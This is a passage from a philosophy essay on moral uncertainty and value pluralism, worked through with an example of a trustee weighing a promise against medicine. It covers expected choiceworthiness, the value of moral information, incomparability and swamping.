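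The agreement depends on the numbers. If five times as much were at stake according to My Favourite Theory, C would average −2 and B would average 2, and the trustee would again have conflicting advice. Tarsney sees no reason to expect the rules will always agree eventually, because conflicting rules are possible at every level. Sepielli accepts that some people may have to take a "leap of faith", but says the rules can still help them narrow the choice. For example, a trustee might never settle whether to buy medicine or split the money, but still find that every plausible rule ranks both above buying a yacht.

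In some cases, going up the levels is guaranteed to reduce the disagreement. Suppose two equally plausible rules give an option scores of 60 and 40. At the next level, one rule takes the plain average, 50, while a more cautious rule puts three-quarters of the weight on the lower score and gets 45. Applying the same two rules to 50 and 45 gives 47.5 and 46.25. The gap shrinks to a quarter at each level, and the scores approach about 46.7. This works only if the rules produce scores on a common scale and each higher rule gives real weight to both of the scores below it. If one rule always took the higher score and the other always took the lower, the scores would stay at 60 and 40 at every level.

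Tarsney suggests that real people can stop for the more ordinary reason that thinking takes time. A trustee who has gone up two or three levels can reasonably conclude that going up another isn't worth the time.

### What this means for a pluralist

Suppose fidelity and welfare are both basic values, and a point of fidelity in fact counts twice as much as a point of welfare. Keeping the promise (A) is then worth 200, buying medicine (B) 100, and splitting the money (C) 180. But the trustee thinks a point of fidelity is equally likely to count twice as much as a point of welfare or half as much. The average weight is 1.25, so A scores 125, B 100 and C 135, and under MEC the trustee should split the money. Harman and Weatherson would say the trustee ought to keep the promise, because it is in fact the weightier duty.

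On their view, a trustee who gives each value its correct weight acts rightly, however unsure they feel. Weatherson mentions an example that philosophers have used to defend externalism. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck's moral beliefs are badly mistaken, but he does the right thing, and he would have acted worse if he had hedged against the chance that his society was right.

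Humility could still affect the trustee's beliefs and character. The trustee can keep the promise while admitting that the medicine may have mattered more, and can listen to a critic without resentment. Harman also gives people a reason to reflect on their moral beliefs. She thinks they can be at fault for holding false ones, because failing to see that an act is wrong is partly a failure to care about what makes it wrong. But if the patients' needs really come first, a trustee who spends a month reflecting while they die has done wrong, even if the reflection was sincere.

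This view gives the trustee little help in finding the correct weights. A trustee who cares about the village and the patients to the right degree will tend to choose well, perhaps without being able to explain why. But a trustee who has grown too fond of the village may feel the same, and if told to do what is actually right, both will keep the promise.

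## Whether believing in many values is a kind of uncertainty

Belief in many values is easy to mistake for a kind of doubt, because a monist who is unsure which of two values is basic can do exactly the same sum, and reach the same decision, as a pluralist who is certain that both are. But the numbers in the two sums mean different things, which affects whether the trustee has any reason to wait.

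### The same sum

As before, let *p* be the unsure monist's credence that only welfare counts. Let *q* be the importance that a pluralist gives to welfare, with 1 − *q* left for fidelity. If a point in one column of the table is worth as much as a point in the other, the two trustees score each option as follows:

Unsure monist: *p* × welfare score + (1 − *p*) × fidelity score

Pluralist: *q* × welfare score + (1 − *q*) × fidelity score

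When *p* and *q* are equal, the totals are equal too. At 0.5, both trustees split the money (C). At 0.7, keeping the promise (A) scores 30, buying medicine (B) scores 70 and C scores 60, so both buy medicine. Nobody could tell the two trustees apart just by watching them make these choices. The same holds for any other list of options, unless what an option brings about depends on which moral view is true, as it did with the donor's sealed envelopes.

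Value pluralism resembles moral uncertainty only when the pluralist adds up weighted scores. A pluralist who follows Ross and rejects fixed relative weights for duties has no such total to calculate.

### What the numbers mean

A baker who knows that a cake needs 100 grams each of butter and margarine is not uncertain about the recipe. Another baker, who cannot remember whether it calls for 200 grams of butter or 200 grams of margarine, might use 100 grams of each as a compromise. The mixtures are identical, but only the second baker has a reason to check the recipe.

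A credence is like the second baker's guess, because it should change with the evidence. Suppose both trustees hear a good argument that promises matter only because people rely on them, so that breaking one is bad only for its effects. The unsure monist might raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 and buy the medicine. The pluralist's 0.5 is part of the view being challenged, not a measure of the strength of any evidence. A pluralist who finds the argument strong may become less confident in that whole view, and would then have a new doubt.

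Credence also differs from importance because at most one complete moral theory can be true, so a person who becomes more confident in one must become less confident in the others. But a pluralist who visits a hospital and realises that suffering matters more than they had thought need not conclude that promises matter any less. Fidelity's share of total importance falls only because its share and welfare's must add up to 1.

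### What three trustees could learn

Three trustees, again assumed to use the same scale, can agree about what to do today and still have very different reasons to keep thinking.

The first gives equal credence to the two single-value views. As calculated earlier, splitting the bequest now scores 60, and learning which view is true would raise the score by 40 points, to 100.

The second trustee is a pluralist who thinks welfare's weight is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The average weight is 0.5, so A and B score 50, C scores 60, and this trustee also splits. If the weight is 0.2, A scores 80, B 20 and C 60, so the trustee would do best to keep the promise. If it is 0.8, A and B swap scores, and medicine is best. Either way, a trustee who knew the weight would score 80 instead of 60, so learning it is worth 20 points.

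The third trustee is a pluralist who is sure that the two values have equal weight. C scores 60, and this trustee has nothing left to find out about morality.

| Trustee | Score of splitting now | Average score after learning the truth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn between two single-value views | 60 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 | 40 |
| Pluralist unsure whether welfare's weight is 0.2 or 0.8 | 60 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 80 | 20 |
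| Pluralist sure of equal weights | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The second trustee gains less than the first because, for the second, both values count whatever their weights turn out to be. If the second trustee buys medicine when the promise mattered more, the choice still scores 20, whereas the torn monist's mistake might score nothing.

Doubt about the weights is not always worth resolving. Suppose a pluralist trustee thinks that welfare's weight is either 0.45 or 0.55. Neither A nor B can then score more than 55, so the trustee should split the money either way and would gain nothing by learning which weight is correct. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, makes a similar point about discovering how one ought to treat risk. Learning that all their options are worse than they thought does not help a person choose if the options still compare in the same way.

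Suppose that finding the answer would take six months and lower every option's score by 10 points, because some patients would die and the library would close for a while. The torn trustee should wait, since 90 is better than 60. The unsure pluralist should also wait, for a score of 70. The sure pluralist would get only 50 by waiting, and so should divide the money today. If the delay lowered every score by 30 points instead, only the torn trustee should wait.

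The sure pluralist may still have something to investigate, such as whether a cheaper supplier would leave more money for the library. Finding a split that scored 70 on both sides would gain 10 points without answering any moral question. But neither believing in two values nor finding it painful to choose between them is by itself a reason to delay.

### Doubt about pluralism itself

Pluralism is one moral theory among several, and a person can have more or less credence in it. Few people who have read the arguments for monism could be completely sure that monism is false. Under MEC, pluralism is another theory in the average, with its own score for each option.

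A trustee might have a credence of 0.5 that only welfare counts and 0.5 that welfare and fidelity count equally. On the first view, options A, B and C score 0, 100 and 60. On the second, they score 50, 50 and 60. The averages are 25, 75 and 60, so the trustee should choose B and buy the medicine.

In effect, this trustee gives welfare a share of 0.75. Two-thirds of that share comes from their credence in the monist view and one-third from the importance of welfare within the pluralist view. Someone who was certain that welfare deserved three-quarters of the weight would make the same choice, but would have nothing to learn. The trustee with divided credence could learn that pluralism is true and split the money, which would score 60, or learn that monism is true and buy medicine, which would score 100. The average is 80, which is 5 more than the trustee could expect without learning which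 view is true.

Growing confidence in pluralism can be a reason to stop deliberating. Suppose a trustee's credence in equal-weight pluralism is *r*, and the rest is divided equally between the two single-value views. Splitting the money is best for now, and learning the truth would gain 40 × (1 − *r*) points. The gain is 40 at *r* = 0 but only 4 at *r* = 0.9, so a trustee who has become 90 per cent sure that both values count equally should usually stop deliberating and split the money.

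### The price of moral knowledge

Decision analysts have long used calculations like these to work out, for example, how much a trader should pay for a reliable weather forecast. MacAskill and colleagues apply the method to ethics. They imagine a foundation with $10 million to spend on either malaria prevention or a campaign to free laying hens from cages. Malaria prevention would provide one year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. The campaign would improve the lives of 3,800 hens for every $100, or 380 million hens in total.

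The head of the foundation is 99 per cent sure that helping hens has no value. She has a 1 per cent credence that sparing a hen the cage is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. If it is, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million human years. Its expected value is 1 per cent of that, or 38,000 years, so she should choose malaria prevention. But she has a 1 per cent chance of discovering that the campaign would do 3.7 million years more good than malaria prevention, so learning the truth is worth 37,000 years. At $100 a year, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer, even though she thinks it probably won't change her decision.

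In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a student can become an aid worker and save 100 strangers' lives, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each. She is 95 per cent sure that a benefit to her family matters 100 times as much as the same benefit to strangers, and 5 per cent sure that the two matter equally. They calculate that she should be willing to spend more than 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics, if it took that long to learn which view was right.

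The figure of 16 years depends on holding the value of helping her family constant across the two views. Helping strangers is then 100 times more important than she thought on the view she gives 5 per cent credence. She could instead hold the value of helping strangers constant, so that if she is wrong, her family matters a hundredth as much as she thought. Saving 100 strangers is then worth 100 units on either view. The legal career is worth 660 units if she is right about her family and 6.6 if she is wrong, which averages about 627. Learning that she was wrong would gain her only 93.4 units, and a 5 per cent chance of that is worth less than five. Since each year as a lawyer is worth nearly 16 units, she should give up less than four months to find out. Her credences and her rankings of the two careers are the same in both calculations, so most of the 16 years comes from the choice of what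 to hold constant.

All these figures also assume that study ends in certainty. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, treats such figures as upper limits, and suggests that people estimate the value of real study from how often they have changed their minds and how much difference it made. After reading about factory farming, MacAskill went from great confidence that eating the animals was permissible to great confidence that it was seriously wrong, but most reading changes a person's view less. If study would leave the torn trustee 80 per cent sure of one view or the other, it would be worth 20 points instead of 40. If it would leave the pluralist, who is choosing between weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for welfare, 80 per cent sure of the higher weight, the average weight would be 0.68 and the gain from study would fall from 20 points to 8.

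MacAskill thinks moral philosophy could be enormously valuable to humanity. A hedonist's ideal future might be mostly people enjoying blissful drugs, while someone who valued knowledge and art would think that future nearly worthless. If humanity settled on the wrong account of value, it could lose almost everything worth having.

The danger is greatest if one of the rival accounts is the whole truth. If pleasure and achievement both matter, a future with plenty of each might fall short of the best without being a disaster, much as the unsure pluralist's mistakes are less serious than the torn monist's. MacAskill also warns that when the stakes are high, philosophers could do immense harm as well as good, for example by spreading seductive but poor arguments.

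### Keeping a choice open

Someone who expects to know more later also has a reason to prefer acts they can undo. MacAskill illustrates this with human extinction. He considers a person who is 80 per cent sure that bringing new people into existence is bad, and 20 per cent sure that it is good to the same degree. If humanity survives, about 200 trillion more people will live. On these credences, letting humanity die out now has a positive expected value, equivalent to preventing 120 trillion bad additions to the world.

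But suppose that 300 years of research would settle the question. About 30 billion people would live in that time, so if there is an 80 per cent chance that their existence is bad, waiting would add an expected 24 billion bad lives. It would also give humanity a 20 per cent chance of discovering that the other 200 trillion lives are good, which amounts to an expected 40 trillion good lives. Even a person who thinks extinction would probably be good should therefore try to prevent it for now, because extinction would be permanent, while later generations could reverse a decision to continue.

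The reason to wait is strong only because waiting does so little harm by comparison and because MacAskill expects moral progress. Waiting does far more harm when a trustee's patients may die in the meantime. The sure pluralist gains nothing from this kind of flexibility, though they might still want a contract they could cancel if the medicine proved faulty.

Some critics object that moral inquiry cannot uncover anything, because there are no moral facts. MacAskill answers that inquiry can be worthwhile as long as people can have better or worse evidence for their moral views. For instance, someone might think that what is right for a person depends on what that person would want if fully rational. Someone with this view should be more hopeful about inquiry than a believer in independent moral facts, since they only have to work out what they value.

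*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay that rejects independent moral truths, argues, however, that a person's values may be "under-defined", so that two equally careful courses of reflection would lead the same person to different convictions. Even the order in which someone meets the arguments could affect the result. One reading list might convince the trustee who is unsure of the weights that welfare's weight is 0.2, and another might convince them that it is 0.8. Either way, the trustee would feel that they had found the answer and that the delay had been worth 20 points, but they would not have corrected any mistake. The same could happen if the library and the medicine are on a par or if it is vague which is better. Reflection might still rule out some weights as absurd, but after that, more reflection would only make the trustee feel surer.

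### Scoring options without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) proposes a way to represent moral doubt without referring to moral theories. According to Aboodi's *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022), Carr has people divide their credence among hypotheses about how valuable their options are. A trustee would ask how much good there was in keeping the promise, buying the medicine or splitting the money, rather than whether utilitarianism or Ross's theory was true. All the hypotheses use the same unit of value, so the trustee can average them directly.

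Carr's method gives a clear picture of the three trustees:

| Trustee | Hypotheses about the value of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Torn between two single-value views | 100, 0, 60 or 0, 100, 60, equally likely |
| Pluralist unsure of the weights | 80, 20, 60 or 20, 80, 60, equally likely |
| Pluralist sure of equal weights | 50, 50, 60 for certain |

In every row the options average 50, 50 and 60, so the trustees all make the same choice. The rows differ in how far the hypotheses lie from those averages, which determines how much each trustee could learn. The table does not record how many basic values a trustee believes in. A monist who was unsure exactly how much welfare each option produced could have the same hypotheses as the pluralist in the second row.

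The method is meant to avoid intertheoretic comparisons, but Aboodi objects that people still have to justify expressing their hypotheses in the same unit. Suppose a man is unsure whether he may eat fish because he does not know whether to trust Peter Singer or Ross. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends one set of numerical values for such choices, and a lost manuscript in which Ross recommends another. With these numbers, he does not need to think about either theory. But he has no reason to believe that one of Singer's points is worth one of Ross's, so he cannot simply average the two sets.

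Aboodi thinks a woman whose doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions may be better placed to compare moral hypotheses. She feels that animal suffering is negligible beside human concerns, but also suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. If the feeling is correct, she scores eating the fish at 1 and going without at −1. If it is a prejudice, her disappointment at missing the meal matters just as much, so going without still scores −1, but eating the fish scores −6. If she finds the two hypotheses equally plausible, eating the fish averages −2.5 and going without averages −1, so she should go without. She can compare scores across the hypotheses because her disappointment has the same value in both.

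On this account, it makes little difference whether someone thinks in terms of theories. The woman's comparison would be no less justified if she attached the name of a theory to each hypothesis. The source of the doubt matters more. A trustee who feels the pull of both the promise and the patients may be able to compare the two on one scale, but one who is torn only because a utilitarian friend and a Kantian friend disagree probably cannot, even if both friends supply numbers.

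Carr's method may face another difficulty. *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* (2018) argues that a seemingly obvious rule is trivially true in some contexts but fails in debates about moral uncertainty. The rule is that if an option's value is 80 according to some hypothesis, a person should enter 80 for it when considering that hypothesis. If so, even a trustee who had expressed all the hypotheses' values in one unit would need a further reason for averaging them.

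### Comparing versions of pluralism

A pluralist who is unsure of the weights needs a common scale just as much as someone undecided between rival theories. If welfare has a weight of 0.2, fidelity counts four times as much as welfare, and if welfare has a weight of 0.8, fidelity counts a quarter as much. The calculation above made the two weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the promise lost importance whenever the medicine gained importance.

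But the trustee might be sure how much the medicine matters and unsure only how much the promise does. As in the unsure monist's case, a point of fidelity is then worth 2.125 points of welfare on average, so the trustee should keep the promise. If the trustee is instead sure how much the promise matters and unsure how much the medicine does, averaging favours the medicine. Averaging favours the split only if the trustee is unsure about both values in the balanced way that the first calculation assumed.

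Tarsney's *Intertheoretic value comparison* (2018) looks for groups of theories that share enough principles to be comparable. Two versions of pluralism share a great deal, since they have the same basic values. In this case they share almost too much, because the trustee could hold either value constant and would get opposite advice depending on which one they chose.

This matters for the wider dispute about whether moral doubt should affect choice. In *Moral Uncertainty and Value Comparison* (2018), Amelia Hicks argues that people sometimes have a rational obligation to consider their moral uncertainty when they deliberate, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Pluralism gives her view some support. If problems of comparison were enough to make doubt between theories irrelevant, they would also make a trustee's doubt about how much a promise weighs irrelevant.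 But that is one of the most ordinary moral doubts, and it would be strange if a sensible trustee could never take it into account.

A pluralist can sometimes find a fixed point outside the dispute, as the woman with the fish did. Suppose the trustee is confident about how bad it would be to humiliate a colleague, whatever the truth about promises and medicine. The trustee can then ask how many such humiliations saving the library would justify if promises are weighty, and how many if they are not, and do the same for the medicine. These estimates would be rough but all in one unit. Without such a fixed point, the trustee cannot tell whether an answer is worth 20 points or 2, and so cannot tell how long to wait for it.

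## Choosing when values cannot be fully compared

A trustee can average over moral theories only if the difference between the options has a numerical size on each theory, and on some theories it does not. Suppose the trustee is 99 per cent sure that only welfare counts, in which case buying medicine (B) is 100 points better than keeping the promise (A). The trustee has a 1 per cent credence in a pluralist theory on which fidelity and welfare are incomparable, so that no gain in one makes up for a loss in the other and the difference between A and B has no size. The average difference is then 0.99 × 100 plus 0.01 × an undefined quantity, which is undefined. MEC therefore does not rank A and B, even though the trustee is nearly certain that B is better.

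MacAskill calls this the problem of infectious incomparability. Lowering the credence from 1 per cent to one in a billion would not help, because any fraction of an undefined quantity is undefined. The problem also arises when the two values only might conflict. A shopper might see a tiny chance that one brand of coffee is slightly better for the growers and slightly worse for the forest than another. If she has any credence in a theory on which those values are incomparable, MEC cannot rank the two brands. Nearly every choice involves some chance of such a conflict, and few people can rule out every theory that makes the values incomparable, so MEC would almost never give an answer.

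### Leaving out theories that give no ranking

A natural response is to ignore any theory that does not rank the options. Jacob Ross (not W. D. Ross) defended a similar rule as a way to set nihilism aside, the view that no option is better than, worse than or equal to any other. Under this rule, a person should choose one option over another if some theories she takes seriously favour it and none favours the reverse. The trustee would therefore buy the medicine.

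MacAskill shows that the rule can lead people in a circle. He imagines a world leader with three policies. Mining uses up scarce resources, so that two billion people live fairly well in a damaged environment. Conservation leaves the environment intact, but the two billion people are poorer. Expansion also leaves it intact but does not limit the population, so ten billion people live at a still lower average level. The leader has some credence in three theories, each of which ranks only one pair of policies:

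- A theory that compares only populations of the same size, by their average welfare, favours mining over conservation.
- A theory on which average welfare and the environment are incomparable values favours conservation over expansion, because the environment is the same and average welfare is higher.
- A theory on which total welfare and equality are incomparable values favours expansion over mining, because it does better on both.

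On Ross's rule, the leader should choose mining over conservation, conservation over expansion, and expansion over mining. MacAskill thinks the rule is tempting because people confuse incomparability with equality. We can safely leave a theory out of the calculation if it counts two options as equally good, because it contributes a difference of zero, but a theory on which they are incomparable gives us no figure to include.

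### Filling in the gaps

MacAskill and colleagues consider filling each theory's gaps in every consistent way. Each "completion" keeps the theory's existing rankings and adds rankings or numbers for the rest. One option then ranks above another if it has the higher average on every completion. This works well when incomparability is mild. For example, a theory might rank an outstanding career as a clarinettist above a mediocre one in philosophy, and leave the two unranked only when both careers would be excellent. Such a theory limits the possible completions, so most pairs of options still get a ranking.

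Radical incomparability is a harder problem, because even a tiny credence in it can leave an agent unable to rank her options. Suppose a woman is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has a 0.01 per cent credence in the view that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. She can save 100 lives, which scores 1,000,000 on utilitarianism, or cure a different person's headache, which scores 1. One completion of the other view, or way of filling in the missing comparisons, gives the headache a score of a trillion and the 100 lives a score of 1. Weighted by her credences, curing the headache then averages about 100 million and saving the lives about one million. On other completions, saving the lives averages higher, so she gets no ranking.

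MacAskill and colleagues reply that she has no reason to let a completion use such enormous numbers. They would give each completion the same variance as utilitarianism, as they do for other theories that lack a common unit. Even on the completion least favorable to saving the lives, the headache then scores 1 and the lives just above 0, while utilitarianism gives roughly the reverse. On average, the lives score about 0.9999 and the headache about 0.0001. The headache could score higher on average only if her credence in the incomparability view were about a half or more.

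Tarsney objected that some of these theories seem to have a common unit. Hedonism and a theory on which pleasure and beauty are incomparable values appear to treat pleasure the same way. MacAskill and colleagues are not convinced that this is a problem, but suggest that equal variance could also settle conflicts between incomparable values *within* a theory. In the bequest, equal variance would make a point of fidelity worth a point of welfare and recommend splitting the money (C). That gives the trustee an answer, but it relies on an exchange rate that does not exist if the theory is true.

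In his earlier thesis, MacAskill instead changed the order of the steps. A person first works out what it would be rational to do if each theory were true, given any gaps in its ranking, and then combines the results. If nihilism were true, it would be permissible either to save a billion people or to let them die. Utilitarianism requires saving them, so someone with credence in both should save them. This does not work for people who think rationality requires picking one completion and sticking to it, because their arbitrary first pick would determine the result.

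The new order stops a small credence in incomparability from spoiling every decision, but it also gives a large credence in incomparability surprisingly little influence. Suppose the trustee is 95 per cent sure that fidelity and welfare are incomparable and 5 per cent sure that only welfare counts. The first theory permits A, B and C, and the second requires B. The trustee therefore seems to be required to buy the medicine, just as a convinced monist would be.

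### Ranges in place of numbers

Jennifer Rose Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* uses ranges of choiceworthiness to represent theories with gaps. These ranges are accurate answers rather than guesses at a hidden figure, just as the most accurate latitude for Chile is 17 to 56 degrees south, not any single number. Carr represents an imprecise theory with a set of scoring functions. She compares the set to a committee that must be unanimous to have an opinion, and attributes to the theory only the claims on which all the functions agree.

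Ranges keep information about how much better one option is than another, which a bare ranking loses. Giving $4,999 to an anti-malaria charity is slightly worse than giving $5,000, and bombing a school is far worse than either. Carr suspects that a theory that could only rank these three options, without showing that the second gap is much larger than the first, might not deserve any credence.

Ranges are harder to use when a person is unsure between two imprecise theories. In one of Carr's examples, someone can buy a friend a small gift or do something else that would produce slightly more happiness. She thinks two theories are equally likely, one that values happiness and generosity and another that values happiness and thrift. The gift is somewhat generous and somewhat thrifty, but it is indeterminate how much value either quality adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gift scores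 1 for happiness, the alternative scores 2, and each theory's extra value adds either 0 or 4 to the gift. If the high figure for generosity always goes with the low figure for thrift, and the reverse, the gift averages 3 and she should buy it. But if she considers every pairing, including the one that adds 0 on both theories, the gift averages only 1 in that case, so the alternative becomes permissible.

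Carr objects that this last pairing treats both generosity and thrift as worthless, although the woman is certain that one of them matters. Yet nothing in the two theories seems to settle which figures belong together. Carr again proposes doing without theories and stating hypotheses about the options themselves, such as that the gift is definitely better than the alternative but by no exact amount. This makes the needed assumption explicit, though someone who has no idea which figures belong together may find the hypotheses just as hard to formulate.

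### Not yet ranked, or not rankable

A trustee who is certain of pluralism has only one theory to consider, and so avoids the problem of pairing figures. But the trustee might still have only a rough idea of how much each value counts. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of incomplete ranking. A ranking is tentatively incomplete if a person has not yet ranked two options but might do so with more thought or information, and assertively incomplete if she holds that they cannot be ranked. A museum director halfway through reading job applications has a tentatively incomplete ranking. If she reads them all and concludes that nobody could rank the best scholar against the best fundraiser, her ranking is assertively incomplete.

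Only tentative incompleteness supports humility about one's choice. A trustee who has not finished weighing the library against the medicine may be about to choose the worse option, which is a reason to be less confident and, if waiting would do little harm, to keep thinking. A trustee who is right that the options cannot be ranked does not have this reason.

In serious moral cases, ignorance is hard to rule out as the reason options feel impossible to rank. A humble trustee will therefore often have to admit that the incompleteness is tentative, meaning that further knowledge might allow a ranking.

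Neither kind makes choice impossible. As Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Sen thought people could aim for an option that is no worse than any alternative, and need not find one that is at least as good as every alternative. When the best two options are incomparable, both can meet the first standard even though no option meets the second.

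### The bequest with a range of weights

Suppose the trustee can say only that welfare's share of the total weight is between 0.3 and 0.8, with the rest going to fidelity. The trustee also has a fourth option, D, which splits the money but loses part of it to needless fees. D scores 40 on both values.

| Option | Total if welfare's weight is 0.3 | Total if it is 0.5 | Total if it is 0.8 | Lowest total in the range |
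|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the promise | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| B: buy medicine | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| C: split the money | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D: wasteful split | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

C ranks above D at every weight in the range, but no other pair of options keeps the same order throughout. Even D beats A if welfare's weight is 0.8, and beats B if it is 0.3. So a trustee who relied only on rankings that hold at every weight could rule out D, which wastes money, but could not choose among A, B and C.

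Isaac Levi proposed that a rational choice must be best on at least one acceptable way of weighing the values. Keeping the promise is best if welfare's weight is below 0.4, splitting the money if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and buying medicine if it is above 0.6. If passing Levi's test is enough to make an option permissible, the trustee may choose any of these three, but not D. Buying medicine is best over a wider part of the range than keeping the promise is, but this does not make it more likely to be right, because the range does not assign probabilities to the weights.

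Under a worst-case rule, the trustee chooses C because its lowest total is 60, compared with 30 for B and 20 for A. Rules named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz use a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest totals. If the trustee gives the lowest total more than 40 per cent of the weight, C still wins. Below 40 per cent, B wins because its highest total is 80.

Of these rules, only the worst-case rule is cautious. Levi's rule allows the trustee to hedge, but also to spend everything on one side. Caution makes most sense if the incompleteness is tentative and the trustee has no idea which weights are more likely to be correct. Splitting the money then guarantees a total of 60, whatever the right weight is. A trustee who had good evidence that welfare's weight was close to 0.8 would waste that evidence by looking only at the worst case.

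If the incompleteness is assertive, no weight is the correct one, so the split does not protect the trustee from getting the weight wrong. The split might still be a fair compromise, since C is at most 20 points below the best option on any weight in the range, while B can be 40 points below and A 60. But that argument is about what the trustee could defend to people with different priorities, so a trustee with no doubts could accept it too.

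Like averaging, the worst-case rule depends on how the trustee sets the scale. The table assumes that the two weights always add up to 1. If a point of welfare is instead always worth 1 and a point of fidelity is worth anything from 0.25 to about 2.33, which gives the same range of ratios, the lowest totals are 25 for A, 100 for B and 75 for C, so the cautious choice is to buy medicine. If a point of fidelity is always worth 1, the lowest totals are 100 for A, about 43 for B and about 86 for C, so the cautious choice is to keep the promise. Levi's rule permits the same three options on every scale, because multiplying all the totals for a given ratio by the same number does not change which option is highest. So a trustee needs a reason for choosing one scale before calling the split the safe option.

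Caution can also go wrong when no good compromise is available. If C were impossible, the worst-case rule would select the wasteful split, D, over both A and B. Yet whatever the weight, either A or B scores at least 50, and tossing a coin between them would average exactly 50. Levi's rule would forbid D. A weaker rule that Sen defended would permit D, because it requires only that D do at least as well as each rival on some weight, which can differ from rival to rival.

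Like My Favourite Theory, Levi's rule can permit a series of choices that leaves the trustee worse off on both values. On Monday, the trustee could give up 10 points of fidelity for 4 of welfare, which is worthwhile if welfare's weight is 0.8. On Friday, the trustee could give up 10 points of welfare for 6 of fidelity, which is worthwhile if welfare's weight is 0.3. Accepting both offers would lose the trustee 6 points of welfare and 4 of fidelity. Carr describes a stricter rule, which requires at least one weighting to support the whole series of choices. No weighting supports accepting both offers, so the trustee may accept either one but not both. Bradley also argues in *Pick the sugar* that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time.

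### Two boxes and a small bonus

Even when someone is sure that two prizes are incomparable, it can be unclear how to choose between *chances* of getting them. Caspar Hare posed a puzzle about such choices in *Take the sugar* (2010), and Doody presents it with two holidays in *Hard Choices Made Harder*.

A woman has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday and, as in the small-improvement argument, adding $20 to either would not change that. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday's voucher goes in a large box and which goes in a regular box. She does not see which voucher went where. She then watches them add $20 to the large box, and has to take one of the boxes home.

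| | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | skiing and $20 | beach and $20 |
| Regular box | beach | skiing |

She may clearly take the large box. Hare's question is whether she *must*.

One argument that she must take the large box is that both boxes give her the same chance of each holiday, but only the large one contains $20. Hare supports this with a simpler case. Suppose there is only one closed box, which contains one of the two vouchers, and she may take it with or without the $20. It would be silly to refuse the money. This choice offers the same prizes at the same odds as the choice between the two boxes, so if only prizes and odds matter, she must take the large box.

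Hare develops this answer into a theory called prospectism, which permits an option if it has the highest average value on at least one way of completing the person's preferences. Each box offers an even chance of skiing and the beach, so the large box has the higher average however she compares the two. Doody puts prospectism in the same family as Levi's rule. Prospectism rejects the regular box for the same reason that Levi's rule rejects the wasteful split.

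The opposing argument relies on what she knows about the contents. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and has no preference. If it landed tails, she is choosing between the beach with $20 and skiing, and again has no preference. So she knows that if she looked inside, she would think it fine to take either box. It seems strange that she should be less free to choose because the lids are closed. Bales and colleagues defend the principle behind this: an option is permissible if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They argue that the single box is different because there she would be better off with the money whichever way the coin landed.

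They also deny that the $20 gives her a reason to take the large box while nothing gives her a reason to take the regular one. If the large box holds skiing, taking it means giving up the beach. To show that counting items separately is misleading, they describe someone who has lost everything in a fire and is offered two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for casual clothes, again placed by a coin toss. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box and each box also contains a suit. This person's strongest preference by far is to have both a suit and casual clothes. Item by item, the right-hand box offers the same chances and an extra dollar, but the left-hand box is the sensible choice because only it could provide both.

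This example defeats the argument from separate items, but not the argument from odds. Only the left-hand box offers a chance of the best *combination*, so prospectism recommends it too. Doody gives a harder case for prospectism. The woman can pay $2.50 to get the large box, which leaves her $17.50 of the bonus, or she can roll a die. She gets the regular box if she rolls a 1 and the large box free otherwise. Rolling gives her an average bonus of about $16.67, so prospectism requires her to pay. But she will never like the result of rolling less than what she would have got by paying, and five times out of six she gets the same holiday and $2.50 more.

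Doody shows that anyone who avoids this result by letting her roll the die must give up another plausible principle. Doody thinks the best candidate is transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Giving that up could leave her open to a series of trades that costs her money and returns her to where she started. Both answers to Hare's puzzle therefore have odd consequences, and Hare himself presents it as a choice that decision theorists face.

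The case for taking the bonus is stronger when the prizes go to other people. Suppose one box contains a grant for the village library, the other contains a grant for the patients' medicine, and the bonus goes to whichever group benefits from the box the trustee takes. Before anyone looks inside, both the villagers and the patients would want the trustee to take the box with the bonus, because it gives each group the same chance of a grant as the other box and a larger grant if they win. A trustee who took the other box could truthfully say that its contents were not worse, but would have turned down a gamble that everyone affected preferred.

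## Whether moral doubt leads to moderate or extreme action

When every theory gives the options numerical values on a common scale, MEC produces an answer, but the answer need not be cautious. Suppose the trustee is 95 per cent sure that only welfare counts and 5 per cent sure that only fidelity does. If a point is worth the same in both columns of the table, the trustee should buy the medicine. But suppose the trustee also thinks that if the fidelity view is true, a hundred times as much is at stake. Options A, B and C then score 10,000, 0 and 6,000 for fidelity, and their averages are:

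- A (keep the promise): 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 500
- B (buy medicine): 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95
- C (split the money): 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 6,000 = 357

Under MEC, the trustee should give everything to the library, despite being 95 per cent sure that this is the worst of the three options. The compromise, a split, would be best only if the stakes on the fidelity view were between about 12.7 and 28.5 times those on the welfare view. Below that range medicine would be best, and above it, as here, the library gets everything.

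Philosophers call it swamping, or sometimes fanaticism, when a theory with little credence controls the decision because it assigns very large stakes. Normalising the two theories would cancel the factor of 100, but a trustee who believes the stakes differ would then be ignoring part of their own view.

### Swamping in population ethics

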